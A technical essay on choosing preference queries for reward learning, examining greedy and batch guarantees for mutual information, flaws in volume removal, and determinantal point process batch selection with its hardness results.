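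This failure can occur even when answers are error-free. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%. A question that separates the third candidate from the other two is worth 0.47 bits. If another answer has already ruled out the first candidate, the remaining two are equally likely, and the same question is worth a full bit. In contrast, the expected probability that the question rules out falls from 0.18 to 0.10. Mutual information gives as much credit for splitting a small remaining group as for splitting a large one, which makes it a better measure of progress but means that the adaptive guarantee does not apply.

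### A theorem about asking one question at a time

Bıyık and colleagues choose each preference query to maximise mutual information under the current posterior. In Theorem 2, they state that this sequence, with ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the optimal sequence, is at least 1 − ε times as informative. With equal numbers of questions, the bound is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. To prove this, they note that mutual information is monotone and submodular, then cite the standard result for greedy selection. That result applies to sets fixed in advance, but their robot chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

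The theorem still holds if "the optimal sequence" means the best fixed list of k questions. After any answers, the posterior is a new prior and further answers are independent given w, so set submodularity still holds. The 1978 argument then shows that each question closes, on average, at least 1/k of the gap between what the robot has learned and what the best list would provide.

If the optimal sequence may itself react to answers, the theorem is false. Consider a robot that can ask one person 200 questions, all with error-free answers, from a pool with three kinds of question:

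- There are 200 topics, and on each the person has a 1% chance of holding unusual views. One screening question per topic reveals whether they do.
- Each topic also has 200 follow-up questions. If the person's views on the topic are unusual, each follow-up is a coin flip. Otherwise the answers are entirely predictable.
- There are 200 one-off questions, each with a 1.1% chance of an unexpected answer that is unrelated to anything else.

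This fits a linear reward model if each question tests a separate feature and the weights are correlated within a topic. Before any answers are known, a one-off question provides 0.087 bits of information, a screening question 0.081 and a follow-up 0.045. The greedy policy therefore selects all 200 one-off questions and gains 17.5 bits. No fixed list of 200 questions provides more, because submodularity means that a list provides at most the sum of its questions' individual scores.

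A better policy asks screening questions until it finds a topic with unusual views, which takes 87 questions on average when the search stops at 200. It spends the rest on follow-ups that yield one bit each, and learns about 120 bits in total. The greedy policy gets less than 15% of that, well below 63%. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) describes the general problem that accepting modest gains early can lead to larger ones later, a trade-off that a greedy method never makes.

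I built this example to defeat the greedy policy, and a robot with four driving features has far fewer than 40,000 follow-up questions. Something similar could happen with a language model if people agree on most topics but a few people have detailed, unusual preferences on some topics. A greedy learner could then use its budget on these isolated preferences.

### Guarantees that allow for wrong answers

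*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that, for some classes of problem, greedy information gathering collects nearly the maximum information even when noise is persistent, meaning that repeating a question brings back the same wrong answer. The guarantee requires that the possible outcomes remain sufficiently distinguishable despite the noise. The paper also gives examples where they are too hard to tell apart and the greedy policy fails to pick informative questions.

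Chattopadhyay and colleagues extend their bound to answers that are wrong with a fixed probability ε. The expected number of questions needed for an accurate prediction is then at most

H / (h(½ + δ) − h(ε)).

With 1,024 equally likely candidates and splits no worse than 70/30, the bound is 24 questions if 10% of answers are wrong and about 250 if 27% are. At 30%, the denominator reaches zero, so there is no finite bound. In the screening example, the answers are error-free but the splits are 99/1, so the bound is about 12 times the fewest questions any policy could need.

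Preference answers and reward weights don't quite fit these assumptions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends on the difference in reward, so it varies between questions and between candidate weights. Continuous weights also have to be replaced by a finite list before H makes sense. The formula is still a reasonable rough check on a pool of questions. If no question in the pool has an answer that is both hard to predict and reliable, greedy selection has no useful guarantee.

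Greedy selection still often works well in practice. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) reports good performance on many real datasets, though its task is choosing which features of an example to measure before classifying it. Another option is to switch to an objective that remains adaptive submodular under noise, as the equivalence-class algorithm EC2 does.

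### What a learner loses by not waiting

Questions in the same batch can't be chosen using each other's answers. For the 1,024 exchange rates, ten questions in a single batch mark ten points on a line, so their answers only narrow the true rate to one of 11 intervals. Smaller batches narrow it further because each batch's questions can all fall within the interval left after the previous batch.

| How the ten questions are asked | Distinguishable outcomes | Information | Probability ruled out |
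|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of ten | 11 | 3.5 bits | 91% |
| Two batches of five | 36 | 5.2 bits | 97% |
| Five batches of two | 243 | 7.9 bits | 99.6% |
| One at a time | 1,024 | 10 bits | 99.9% |

A single batch provides about a third as much information as asking one question at a time, but it rules out almost as much probability. To identify the rate with certainty, a single batch would need all 1,023 questions. The guarantees below apply to adaptive submodular objectives, and the main example for preference queries is the probability ruled out, shown in the last column. A method can therefore be guaranteed a high share of that objective and still lose much of the information.

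Chen and Krause (2013), in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, proved that greedily built batches are competitive with the best policy that also works in batches. According to Esfandiari and colleagues, the proof requires the stronger versions of adaptive monotonicity and submodularity, and the greedy method asks at most a polylogarithmic factor more questions than that policy. Under the stronger monotonicity condition, no possible answer can lower the value. Information gain violates this condition because a surprising answer can increase uncertainty.

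The choice of benchmark matters even more. In the exchange-rate example, Chen and Krause's result compares one batch of ten with another batch of ten, so it doesn't address the gap between 3.5 and 10 bits. Tang and Yuan (2021), in *Partial-Adaptive Submodular Maximization*, remark without proof that the ratio becomes arbitrarily bad against the best fully adaptive policy. However, a simple argument gives a lower bound on the ratio for any given batch size. If each batch has r questions, the first question in each is the one that the fully adaptive greedy policy would ask at that point, and by adaptive monotonicity the others don't lower the value on average. The batches therefore achieve at least 1 − e^(−1/r) of the best policy's value, or about 10% for batches of ten and 1% for batches of a hundred.

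In the worst case, the best possible guarantee is not far above that floor. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that no policy with batches of fixed size r can guarantee more than a share of the order of (log r)²/r. In their example, the pool consists of hidden groups, each twice as large as the next, and the value is the number of groups that the selected items cover. Selecting an item reveals every other member of its group, so a learner who selects one item at a time can cover a new group each time. A first batch of ten, chosen before any groups are known, covers fewer than four groups on average, and a first batch of a hundred covers about seven. A preference answer reveals far less than the membership of a whole group, so this example is possible under the assumptions but is a poor forecast for preference queries.

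### Letting the batch size vary

Esfandiari and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the batch size vary. For any adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular objective, their policy selects k items from a pool of n in on the order of log n · log k rounds and achieves nearly 1 − 1/e of the value of the best fully adaptive policy. They also prove that achieving any constant share of that value requires at least on the order of log n rounds.

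The number of rounds is logarithmic, but the constants are large. If the guarantee is allowed to drop to 33%, the formula in the proof gives about 53,000 rounds for choosing 100 questions from a pool of 500,000, while asking one at a time takes only 100. For choosing a million questions from a pool of ten million, it gives about 148,000 rounds, or roughly seven questions per round. Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 batches. The proof's constants are probably loose, but the theorem doesn't currently justify batches as large as Meta's.

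The paper's rule for ending a batch is more useful than the bound. Before adding a question, the policy compares the best expected gain available without the pending answers to the expected best gain if it waited for them. It sends the batch when the first falls below a chosen fraction of the second, such as 90%.

To illustrate this with the surprising-answer example, suppose the pool also has a question about an unrelated feature, worth 0.200 bits. The learner first picks the question worth 0.211 bits. Without its answer, the unrelated question is the better second choice, because another question on the same feature is worth only 0.120 bits on average. If the learner waited for the answer, it would ask about the same feature again after a surprising answer, gaining 0.531 bits, and otherwise ask the unrelated question. The expected gain from the second question would then be 0.260 bits.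 Choosing without waiting achieves 77% of that gain, so a 90% threshold would end the batch after one question. This calculation can be done for mutual information, even though the theorem does not cover it.

Tang and Yuan use a rule that takes less computation. They end a batch when the k best remaining questions, scored without the pending answers, are together worth less than a fraction α of what the k best were worth when the batch began. Their policy achieves at least α/e of the best fully adaptive value, so α = 0.5 guarantees 18%. The constant is lower than Esfandiari and colleagues' partly because the result also covers objectives whose value can fall when an item is added. Their bound on the number of batches requires a stronger assumption than adaptive submodularity.

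Both rules tie the batch size to how much the pending answers would change the next choice, and noisy answers usually change it less. Suppose there are four equally likely exchange rates and two questions to ask. With error-free answers, the best batch provides 1.5 bits and asking one at a time provides 2, so the batch keeps 75% of the information. If each answer is right only 73% of the time, the best batch asks the middle question twice and provides 0.29 bits, while asking one at a time provides 0.31, so the batch keeps 93%. Large batches therefore lose the least information per question when individual answers are unreliable, and the most when a few dependable answers could redirect the search.

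## Volume removal, an objective that a useless question can maximise

The total probability ruled out is adaptive submodular, but using it assumes that people never make mistakes. Volume removal extends it to noisy answers and keeps the guarantee. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* to learn how people want a simulated car to drive. The guarantee is correct, but a question whose answer provides no information can get the highest possible score.

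### Multiplying without rescaling

Volume removal skips the last step of Bayes' rule, which rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and measures how much of the total each answer removes. In the earlier example with four equally likely candidates and ψ = (1, 0), the two candidates that favour the answer keep 18% each and the other two keep 7% each. The total falls to 50%, so the answer removes half of the volume.

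In general, if the learner expects the answer "A" with probability p, that answer removes 1 − p of the volume, and the answer "B" removes p. The expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Sadigh and colleagues maximise the smaller of the two possible losses instead. Both versions rank queries in the same order and are highest when p is one half.

The argument for adaptive submodularity is the same as for error-free answers, except that a and b are now the volumes that would remain after "A" and after "B". Each earlier answer multiplies every candidate's share by at most one, so a and b can still only shrink. Greedy volume removal therefore removes at least 63% as much volume as the best adaptive policy when both ask the same number of questions, and at least 95% as much when the greedy method asks three times as many.

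This theorem compares two amounts of removed volume, neither of which measures how well the learner knows w. Some of the method's developers later acknowledged this in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), writing that the result "does not say much about the learning performance" because the volume comes from the unnormalised distribution.

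The volume left after a series of answers is the probability that the learner would have assigned in advance to exactly that series. Removing a lot of volume therefore means getting answers that were hard to predict. If people never err, answers are hard to predict only because w is unknown, so unpredictable answers are informative. But guesses also remove volume, without giving any information about w, if people sometimes guess.

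### Two identical clips

A question that shows the same clip twice maximises the objective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks each option with probability p = ½, whatever w is, so the expected loss is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. This is the maximum for a question with two options, since 2p(1 − p) never exceeds ½. Bıyık and colleagues proved this in 2019 for questions with any number of options K, where the maximum is 1 − 1/K.

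Their printed proof contains a slip that does not affect the result. It squares the probability of each answer before averaging over the candidates for w, but the objective averages first. Squaring first would give an evenly split question with error-free answers a score of zero, yet the paper correctly describes such a question as another global optimum.

Asking about identical clips halves the volume every time. After ten such questions, the robot has removed 99.9% of the volume, leaving 1/1,024. But every candidate has lost the same share, so rescaling restores the original probabilities exactly and the robot has learned nothing. No policy can expect to remove more volume with ten two-option questions, so this policy reaches 100% of the best possible value, well above the guaranteed 63%.

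Volume removal can also rank the identical pair above a very good question. If the person would answer a question without error and the learner expects "A" with probability 60%, the answer provides 0.97 bits of information but removes only 48% of the volume on average, less than the identical pair.

Volume removal does discourage some repetition. The table compares pairs of questions, assuming that each reliable question gets the right answer 98% of the time and that the weights are equally likely to be positive or negative.

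| Pair of questions | Volume removed | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The same reliable question twice | 53% | 0.96 bits |
| One reliable question and one identical pair | 75% | 0.87 bits |
| Reliable questions on two different features | 75% | 1.74 bits |

The objective gives a low score to repeating a reliable question, because the second answer is easy to predict from the first. A question that compares two identical clips counts as perfectly diverse, because its answer cannot be predicted from any other answer. A batch can therefore have no redundancy even if half of its questions are useless.

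### Why the method worked anyway

Sadigh and colleagues found that volume removal learned a simulated driver's reward faster than methods that lacked either active selection or query synthesis. Bıyık and colleagues attribute such successes to the difficulty of the optimisation. The solver searches over continuous trajectories to maximise an objective that is not concave, so it usually stops at a local optimum before finding a pair of identical trajectories.

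If that is right, better optimisation makes the method worse. An exhaustive search of a finite pool cannot get stuck in a local optimum, so it loses the protection that local optima gave. A random pool is unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but it can contain pairs with very small feature differences. Answers to these pairs are close to 50/50 whatever the posterior, while a pair with a large feature difference scores as well only if it divides the posterior evenly. *APReL* (2021), a software library that includes volume removal among its query-selection methods, describes the resulting queries as often showing very similar trajectories.

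A computational shortcut offers a different protection. To sample from the posterior faster, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley-Terry probability with

min(1, exp(I w·ψ)),

where I is +1 if the person prefers the first option and −1 otherwise. A candidate that favours the given answer keeps all of its volume, and one that opposes it loses more as the difference in reward grows. For identical clips ψ is zero, so the expression equals one for every candidate and either answer, and no volume is lost.

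The next table applies both formulas to a single question about one weight, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

| Difference in the feature | Volume removed, Bradley-Terry | Volume removed, approximation | Information, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 49% | 0.87 bits |
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 0.16 bits |
| 0 (identical clips) | 50% | 0% | 0 bits |

In this example, the approximation ranks the questions correctly, while the exact formula gives them the same score. But the approximate values for the two answers add up to more than one, so they are not probabilities, and the proof of the guarantee no longer applies. Bıyık and Sadigh explicitly ignore the approximation error in their convergence theorem, so the theorem covers only the exact formula, which a useless question can maximise.

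This also limits what we can infer from successful experiments. In a study by Biyik and colleagues, ten people each answered 150 queries per task, chosen in batches using volume removal. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving. This is good evidence that the whole procedure can work, but the success may be due to the approximation, the pool or the batch heuristic rather than the objective in the theorem.

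### Hard and easy questions

Identical clips are the extreme case of a hard question. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite, and the person prefers whichever of two speeds is nearer to it. Volume removal may select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. A perfect answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds. Comparing 3 and 7 also splits the range at 5, and most people could answer that question.

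Mutual information distinguishes these questions because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the learner's. If the learner predicts a 50/50 split for both questions, its uncertainty is 1 bit for each. The person's uncertainty is close to 1 bit for the hard question and much lower for the easy one. Bıyık and colleagues point out that mutual information takes the same order of computation as volume removal, so computation is no reason to leave out the person's uncertainty.

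A 2019 study compared volume removal with mutual information on a linear dynamical system and three simulated robotics tasks, using 100 simulated people and a pool of 500,000 queries. Depending on the task, the simulated people gave an average of 5.1 to 6.0 wrong answers to questions chosen by volume removal and 2.8 to 3.5 to questions chosen by mutual information. The gap was largest among the early questions. Mutual information also learned the reward weights faster on every task.

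The researchers then tested the methods with people, 15 on two simulations and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen them. People rated the questions chosen by mutual information as easier on all three tasks. In both simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. Easy questions are useful only if they lead to a better reward, so the most important comparison was of the behaviour that each learned reward produced in the simulations. People preferred the behaviour from the reward learned with mutual information.

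Letting people answer "about equal" only partly fixes the problem. Bıyık and colleagues note that with this third answer, an identical pair is no longer the global optimum. In their model, a threshold δ sets how large a difference in reward must be for people to notice it. With their setting of δ = 1 and the weight of +1 or −1 from the last table, an identical pair removes 64% of the volume and provides 0 bits of information. A pair with a difference of 1 removes 66% and provides 0.18 bits, while a pair with a difference of 4 removes only 54% but provides 0.90 bits. The identical pair therefore still scores higher than the most informative of the three. In the simulations, mutual information kept a significant advantage over volume removal when the extra answer was available.

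Mutual information also gives a natural rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information and stop when no question is worth its cost. They call this rule optimal, but their proof uses ordinary submodularity, so it only covers questions fixed in advance. In the earlier surprising-answer example, the first question is worth 0.211 bits, so if each question costs 0.22 bits, a learner following the rule asks nothing. But asking the first question, and the second only if the first answer is surprising, gives an expected net gain of about 0.05 bits, because the second question is worth 0.531 bits after a surprising answer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that information gain is not adaptive submodular, but they keep the stopping rule.

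### A batch theorem that any filler satisfies

When Bıyık and Sadigh extended volume removal to batches, they wrote the objective as the entropy of the answers given the weights:

H(y₁, …, y_k | w).

The batch objective was intended to favour informative batches without redundant questions. However, it equals the noise term that mutual information subtracts, which is the uncertainty that would remain in the answers if the person's preferences were known. When errors are independent, this term is a sum over the queries, so it gives no credit for diversity. If answers are right about 98% of the time, two copies of a question score 0.26 bits, and so do two questions on different features. Two questions that each compare identical options score 2 bits, the maximum, because the answers are random. Maximising this objective therefore selects the questions that people are most likely to answer by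 guessing.

Top-k selection finds the best batch for the objective as Bıyık and Sadigh write it, because the objective conditions on a known w, which makes the answers independent. They describe top-k selection as an approximation that wrongly assumes this independence, so they may have meant the entropy of the answers under the current posterior, without conditioning on w. That entropy is lower for batches that repeat questions, but it is still high for questions that people can only answer by guessing. The 2024 paper by Biyik and colleagues replaces the objective with the joint mutual information of the batch.

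In the 2018 method, diversity comes from a separate step that Bıyık and Sadigh call successive elimination. The algorithm starts with the 200 queries that have the highest individual scores. It repeatedly finds the two whose feature differences are closest and drops the lower-scoring one, until ten remain. This removes near-copies, but distance between feature differences is an imperfect guide to redundancy. Swapping the two clips in a query changes ψ = (4, 0) to (−4, 0). These are 8 apart, while (4, 0) and (0, 3) are only 5 apart, so the same question in reverse order counts as more different than a question about another feature.

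Their convergence theorem, Theorem 3.1, covers both successive elimination and top-k selection. Its proof counts only the best query in each batch, so it guarantees 1 − ε times the volume removed by the best adaptive strategy only after b·ln(1/ε) times as many queries, where b is the batch size. With batches of ten and ε = 0.05, that is about 30 times as many, so if the best strategy uses 20 queries, the theorem guarantees 95% of the volume it removes only after about 600.

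The proof requires the batch to always include the highest-scoring query in the pool. Top-k selection takes this query directly, and successive elimination keeps it because it drops a query only when a higher-scoring one is nearby. The proof also requires the highest-scoring query to remove the most volume. This holds if the score is the entropy of the answer under the current posterior, but not in general if it is the entropy given w.

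The proof doesn't use the other nine queries, so the theorem would still hold if they were all copies of the best query, or all about a feature whose weight is already known. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer successive elimination to top-k selection, which has the same guarantee without trying to diversify the batch.

The theorem does not cover two of the methods designed for diversity, medoid selection and boundary medoid selection, because either can discard the highest-scoring query. Medoid selection groups the shortlist into clusters and takes the most central query from each. Boundary medoid selection does the same using only queries on the outer edge of the shortlist. These methods may still choose better batches, because the theorem gives only a worst-case lower bound and does not describe typical performance.

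Exact Bradley-Terry volume removal would score some filler questions higher than the proof assumes. Nine questions that each offer two identical options remove 99.8% of the volume on their own. Adding them to one good question would nearly maximise the objective but add no information about w.

### Options that are too different to compare

Selecting queries by mutual information avoids pairs of identical clips, but which other queries it favours depends on the model of the person. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice gets easier as the difference in reward grows. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also struggle when two items are so different that they share no basis for comparison.

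They represent each person as an ideal point w in a space of items and assume that people prefer items closer to it. Let d_A and d_B be the squared distances from w to the two items. In the usual version, the probability of choosing A is the logistic function of k(d_B − d_A), with k constant. Confidence then grows without limit as the items move apart. Nadagouda and colleagues instead assume that people judge large distances less precisely, and use the logistic function of

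(d_B − d_A) / (σ₀ √(d_A² + d_B²)),

where σ₀ sets the amount of noise.

To see the difference, suppose a person's ideal point is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the two items are at equal distances on either side of zero. The table uses k = 1 and σ₀ = 0.3.

| Distance of each item from zero | Usual model: chance of choosing the nearer item | Information | New model: chance of choosing the nearer item | Information |
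|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.03 bits | 71% | 0.14 bits |
| 1 | 98% | 0.87 bits | 97% | 0.78 bits |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 1.00 bits | 71% | 0.14 bits |

A learner using the usual model would choose the most distant pair. If the new model describes people correctly, that question provides only 0.14 bits instead of the full bit the learner expects, and the learner will update its beliefs too confidently after the answer. Volume removal would give all three pairs the same score under either model, because both predict a 50/50 answer for each pair.

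Their method, Info-Synth, constructs a query directly instead of scoring every query in a pool. It approximates the posterior as a Gaussian and places the midpoint of the two items at its mean, which makes the answers equally likely. It then separates the items along the direction in which w is most uncertain and searches for the distance that makes answers most reliable. Placing the midpoint at the mean is enough to maximise volume removal, even if the two items are identical, but the question is informative only because of the direction and distance chosen afterwards.

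A synthesised item may not exist in a fixed collection, such as a set of written summaries. Replacing each synthesised item with the nearest available one can produce a pair with the wrong direction or separation. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore filter the available pairs by how well they match the ideal query as a pair, then compute mutual information only for those left. On Reddit summaries, this approached the accuracy of scoring the full pool and took much less time per query. In simulated tuning of a robot's controller, Info-Synth did at least as well as searching a sampled pool.

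These experiments measure how quickly the algorithm learns. They don't test whether people find very different items hard to compare, which is plausible for a short joke and a long legal summary but less so for two drives when one ends in a crash. The right response model probably depends on the task, and a learner could check by repeating some questions that compare very different items.

Info-Synth also selects one query at a time. Its optimum depends only on the current posterior, so running it ten times before any answers arrive would produce essentially the same pair each time. A better model of the person makes each question more useful, but selecting a batch still requires accounting for overlap between the questions.

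## Determinantal point processes and how closely their best batch can be found

Joint mutual information accounts for the overlap between queries, but the number of answer patterns doubles with each added query, so large batches need a simpler method. The one Biyik and colleagues prefer uses a determinant to combine a score for each query with a similarity for each pair. Finding the batch with the largest determinant is a well-studied problem, but its guarantees are much weaker than 63%.

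### Scoring a batch with a determinant

A determinantal point process (DPP) is defined by a kernel matrix L with one row and one column for each query in the pool. It selects a batch A with probability proportional to det(L_A), where L_A is the submatrix of L containing the rows and columns for the queries in A. An ordinary DPP can return sets of any size, so batch selection uses a k-DPP, which applies the same rule only to sets of exactly k queries.

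Biyik and colleagues fill in the kernel as follows:

L_ij = q_i^(γ/α) · S_ij · q_j^(γ/α), with S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²).

The score q_i is the mutual information of query i on its own. The similarity S_ij is 1 if two queries have the same feature difference and falls towards 0 as their feature differences move apart. The width σ controls how quickly it falls, and the ratio γ/α controls how much the scores count. When that ratio is 1, a batch of two queries has the determinant

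q₁² · q₂² · (1 − S₁₂²).

Suppose the pool has two questions about speed, with scores of 0.9 and 0.88 bits, and one about lane position, with a score of 0.6 bits. The speed questions are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95, while the better speed question and the lane question have a similarity of 0.1. The determinant for the two speed questions is 0.81 × 0.774 × 0.0975 = 0.061. The determinant for the better speed question and the lane question is 0.81 × 0.36 × 0.99 = 0.289, so the DPP favours the diverse pair by almost five to one.

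If the lane question's score is only 0.2, the diverse pair's determinant falls to 0.032, below that of the near-duplicates. Joint mutual information would still be higher for the diverse pair, at 1.10 bits against 0.97, if both speed questions test the sign of one weight and the lane question tests an unrelated weight. The two measures rank the pairs differently because information from unrelated questions adds up, while the determinant multiplies squared scores. Replacing a score of 0.88 with 0.2 cuts the determinant by 95%, more than the 90% cut from asking nearly the same question twice.

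Multiplication also has the advantage that any batch containing a question with no information, such as a comparison of two identical clips, has a determinant of zero. Volume removal would give that question the highest possible score.

Biyik and colleagues look for the mode of the k-DPP, the batch with the highest probability, instead of drawing a batch at random. In the original example, if the weaker speed question also has a similarity of 0.1 to the lane question, a random draw returns the two speed questions about 10% of the time. Approximating the mode is also faster than drawing a sample.

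### Choosing the width and the trade-off

If σ is very small, even close neighbours have a similarity near zero. The determinant is then the product of the squared scores, and the mode is the batch that top-k selection would choose, except that it avoids exact copies. If σ is very large, all similarities approach 1 and all determinants approach zero. The DPP still ranks pairs by the product of their scores and their distance, because 1 − S² is close to d²/σ² for two queries a distance d apart. But the determinants of larger batches can become too small to compute accurately.

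Biyik and colleagues set σ to the expected distance between the two closest of k points placed at random in a unit cube with one dimension per feature. For ten queries and four features, that is about 0.26. Overlap then reduces the determinant of two queries by only about 2.5% if they are 0.5 apart, but by 86% if they are 0.1 apart. The kernel therefore discourages near-copies and has little effect on queries that are further apart. The rule also assumes a scale for ψ. Its entries run from −1 to 1 if each feature runs from 0 to 1, and features measured in other units could make the same σ far too narrow or too wide.

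The parameter α has two roles. It appears in the kernel, and it's also an exponent on the whole determinant:

det(L_A)^α = (product of q_i^(2γ)) · det(S_A)^α.

A higher α therefore gives diversity more weight. Biyik and colleagues write that α becomes irrelevant when they approximate the mode greedily, because raising every determinant to the same power doesn't change which is largest. That is true for a fixed kernel, but changing α also changes the kernel. Only the ratio γ/α matters, and it matters a lot:

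| γ/α | Two speed questions | Speed and lane (lane score 0.6) | Speed and lane (lane score 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.535 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.289 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.000001 |

At a ratio of 4, the near-duplicates beat the lane question even when its score is 0.6. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, Bıyık, Anari and colleagues tuned γ separately for each robot task. They chose 4 for a robot arm and 0 for the driving simulator, but the choice had little effect on performance, possibly because their shortlist contained only the highest scores, which varied little. When γ is 0, the kernel ignores the scores, and only the shortlist ensures that the questions are informative.

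### Why finding the mode is hard

Many calculations with DPPs are fast, including drawing a random set. But finding the mode, the most probable set, is NP-hard, as *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) notes. No algorithm can therefore find it in polynomial time for every kernel unless P = NP.

Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, give a proof that carries over easily to preference queries. Suppose there are 3k features, and each query raises exactly three of them by the same amount. Let the similarity of two queries be the cosine of the angle between their feature differences. If some batch of k queries covers every feature exactly once, its queries have zero similarity to each other and its determinant is 1. Otherwise, every batch of k contains two queries that share a feature. Their cosine is at least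 1/3, so the batch's determinant is at most 1 − 1/9 = 8/9. An algorithm that always achieved more than 8/9 of the best determinant could therefore decide whether an exact cover exists, and that problem is NP-complete.

For larger batches, the gap grows exponentially. *Exponential Inapproximability of Selecting a Maximum Volume Sub-matrix* (Civril and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) argued that for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 2^(ck) of the best value unless P = NP. Ipsen and Saibaba say that one step of this proof "is not clear", but the conclusion does not depend on it. *On largest volume simplices and sub-determinants* (Di Summa, Eisenbrand and colleagues, 2014) proved a similar result by a different route. The proof converts a graph into a matrix whose largest sub-determinant is 2 to the power of the maximum number of separate odd-length loops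 in the graph. Approximating that number to within a certain percentage is NP-hard, and because the number is an exponent, a percentage error in it becomes an exponentially large error in the determinant. This proof covers batches with as many queries as there are dimensions, and *Randomized Rounding for the Largest Simplex Problem* (Nikolov, 2014) describes a simple way to extend it to smaller batches.

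For a batch of ten, these results rule out very little. Ohsaka's *Some Inapproximability Results of MAP Inference and Exponentiated Determinantal Point Processes* (2021) lists the explicit version of Di Summa and colleagues' factor as just under 2^(k/506). At k = 10 that is 1.014, so even if the asymptotic formula held for such a small batch, it would not rule out an algorithm that always gets within 1.4% of the best determinant.

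NP-hardness also concerns batches whose size grows with the pool. If k stays at ten, trying every batch takes polynomial time but is still far too slow. *On the Parameterized Intractability of Determinant Maximization* (Ohsaka, 2022) shows that, under standard assumptions, no exact algorithm has a running time in which k affects only a separate factor and not the exponent on the pool size. This holds even for kernels of low rank or with very few nonzero entries.

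All of these proofs use kernels constructed to make the problem hard. They explain why nobody has a fast method that works for every kernel, but they don't show that the problem is equally hard with a Gaussian kernel over four driving features. They therefore reveal little about how hard it is for any particular robot.

### What greedy selection can miss

Biyik and colleagues build the batch greedily, adding whichever query gives the largest determinant. Geometrically, each query is a vector whose length is its score (when γ/α is 1), and more similar queries have a smaller angle between them. The determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box that the vectors span. *TWIST* (2026), a paper on making diffusion models produce more varied outputs, gives the greedy step for a kernel made of dot products, in which each new item multiplies the determinant by its squared score times its squared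 distance from the span of the items already chosen.

Suppose the pool contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third vector of length 1.1 at 45 degrees to both. Greedy selection starts with the longest vector, whose squared length is 1.21. Adding either remaining vector multiplies this by ½, because half of that vector's squared length lies along the diagonal. The greedy pair therefore has a determinant of 0.605, while the two perpendicular vectors have a determinant of 1.

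The loss in information can be much smaller than the loss in determinant. In the earlier example with these three directions, starting with the diagonal question lost 9% of the information, compared with 40% of the determinant here.

Greedy selection can do worse if all three vectors are close together. Let two vectors of length 1 lie 10 degrees on either side of a very slightly longer one. Greedy selection takes the middle vector first and ends up with 26% of the best determinant. As the angle shrinks, this share approaches 25%, the lowest possible for a batch of two.

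In general, Civril and Magdon-Ismail report that greedy selection achieves at least 1/k! of the best volume. The determinant is the squared volume, so greedy selection achieves at least 1/(k!)² of the best determinant. They also describe a case where greedy selection achieves at most 1/2^(k−1) of the best volume, and conjecture that no case is worse.

| Result for a batch of ten | Share of the best determinant |
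|---|---|
| Greedy selection, proven minimum | 1 in 13 trillion |
| Greedy selection, worst known case | 1 in 262,000 |
| Maximum coordinate rounding, as stated (1/e^k) | 1 in 22,000 |
| Maximum coordinate rounding, tighter count (k!/k^k) | 1 in 2,756 |

These shares are easier to interpret in bits. For quantities with a joint Gaussian distribution, half the logarithm of the determinant is their entropy, up to a constant, so a factor of 22,000 is a loss of 7.2 bits and a factor of 13 trillion is a loss of 22. Ten preference answers can provide at most 10 bits. The conversion is rough because preference answers are not Gaussian, but it suggests that neither guarantee would rule out a very poor batch.

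A more useful check bounds the best determinant for the pool at hand. A kernel's determinant can't exceed the product of its diagonal entries, so no batch's determinant can exceed the product of the k highest squared scores (again with γ/α at 1). In the speed and lane example, this upper bound is 0.81 × 0.774 = 0.627. The diverse pair has a determinant of 0.289, so it must reach at least 46% of the best value, and it is in fact the best pair. This check gives a much stronger guarantee than the worst-case theorem when the pool contains enough dissimilar queries with high scores.

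### Rounding a fractional batch

Maximum coordinate rounding is the method behind the last two rows of the table. It starts from the idea of choosing fractions of queries. Give each query a weight v_i of at least zero, with the weights adding up to k, and define

g(v) = the sum, over all batches A of size k, of det(L_A) times the product of the weights in A.

If the weights are 1 for the queries in one batch and 0 for all others, g equals that batch's determinant. The maximum of g is therefore at least as large as the best determinant. The logarithm of g is concave, so a solver can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

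The fractions must still be turned into whole queries. Nikolov introduced a relaxation of this kind and rounded it by drawing queries at random in proportion to their weights. The average determinant is at least 1/e^k of the best, but Biyik and colleagues point out that the chance of drawing a batch that good can be exponentially small. Nikolov also gave a deterministic procedure that decides on queries one at a time, but its running time grows faster than the size of the pool. Maximum coordinate rounding instead adds the query with the largest weight to the batch, then solves the problem again for the remaining k − 1 places.

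The proof bounds how much each choice can lose.

1. Every term of g multiplies exactly k weights. It follows that if we multiply each query's weight by the slope of g in that weight and add up the results, we get k·g. The weights add up to k, so the weighted average slope is g.
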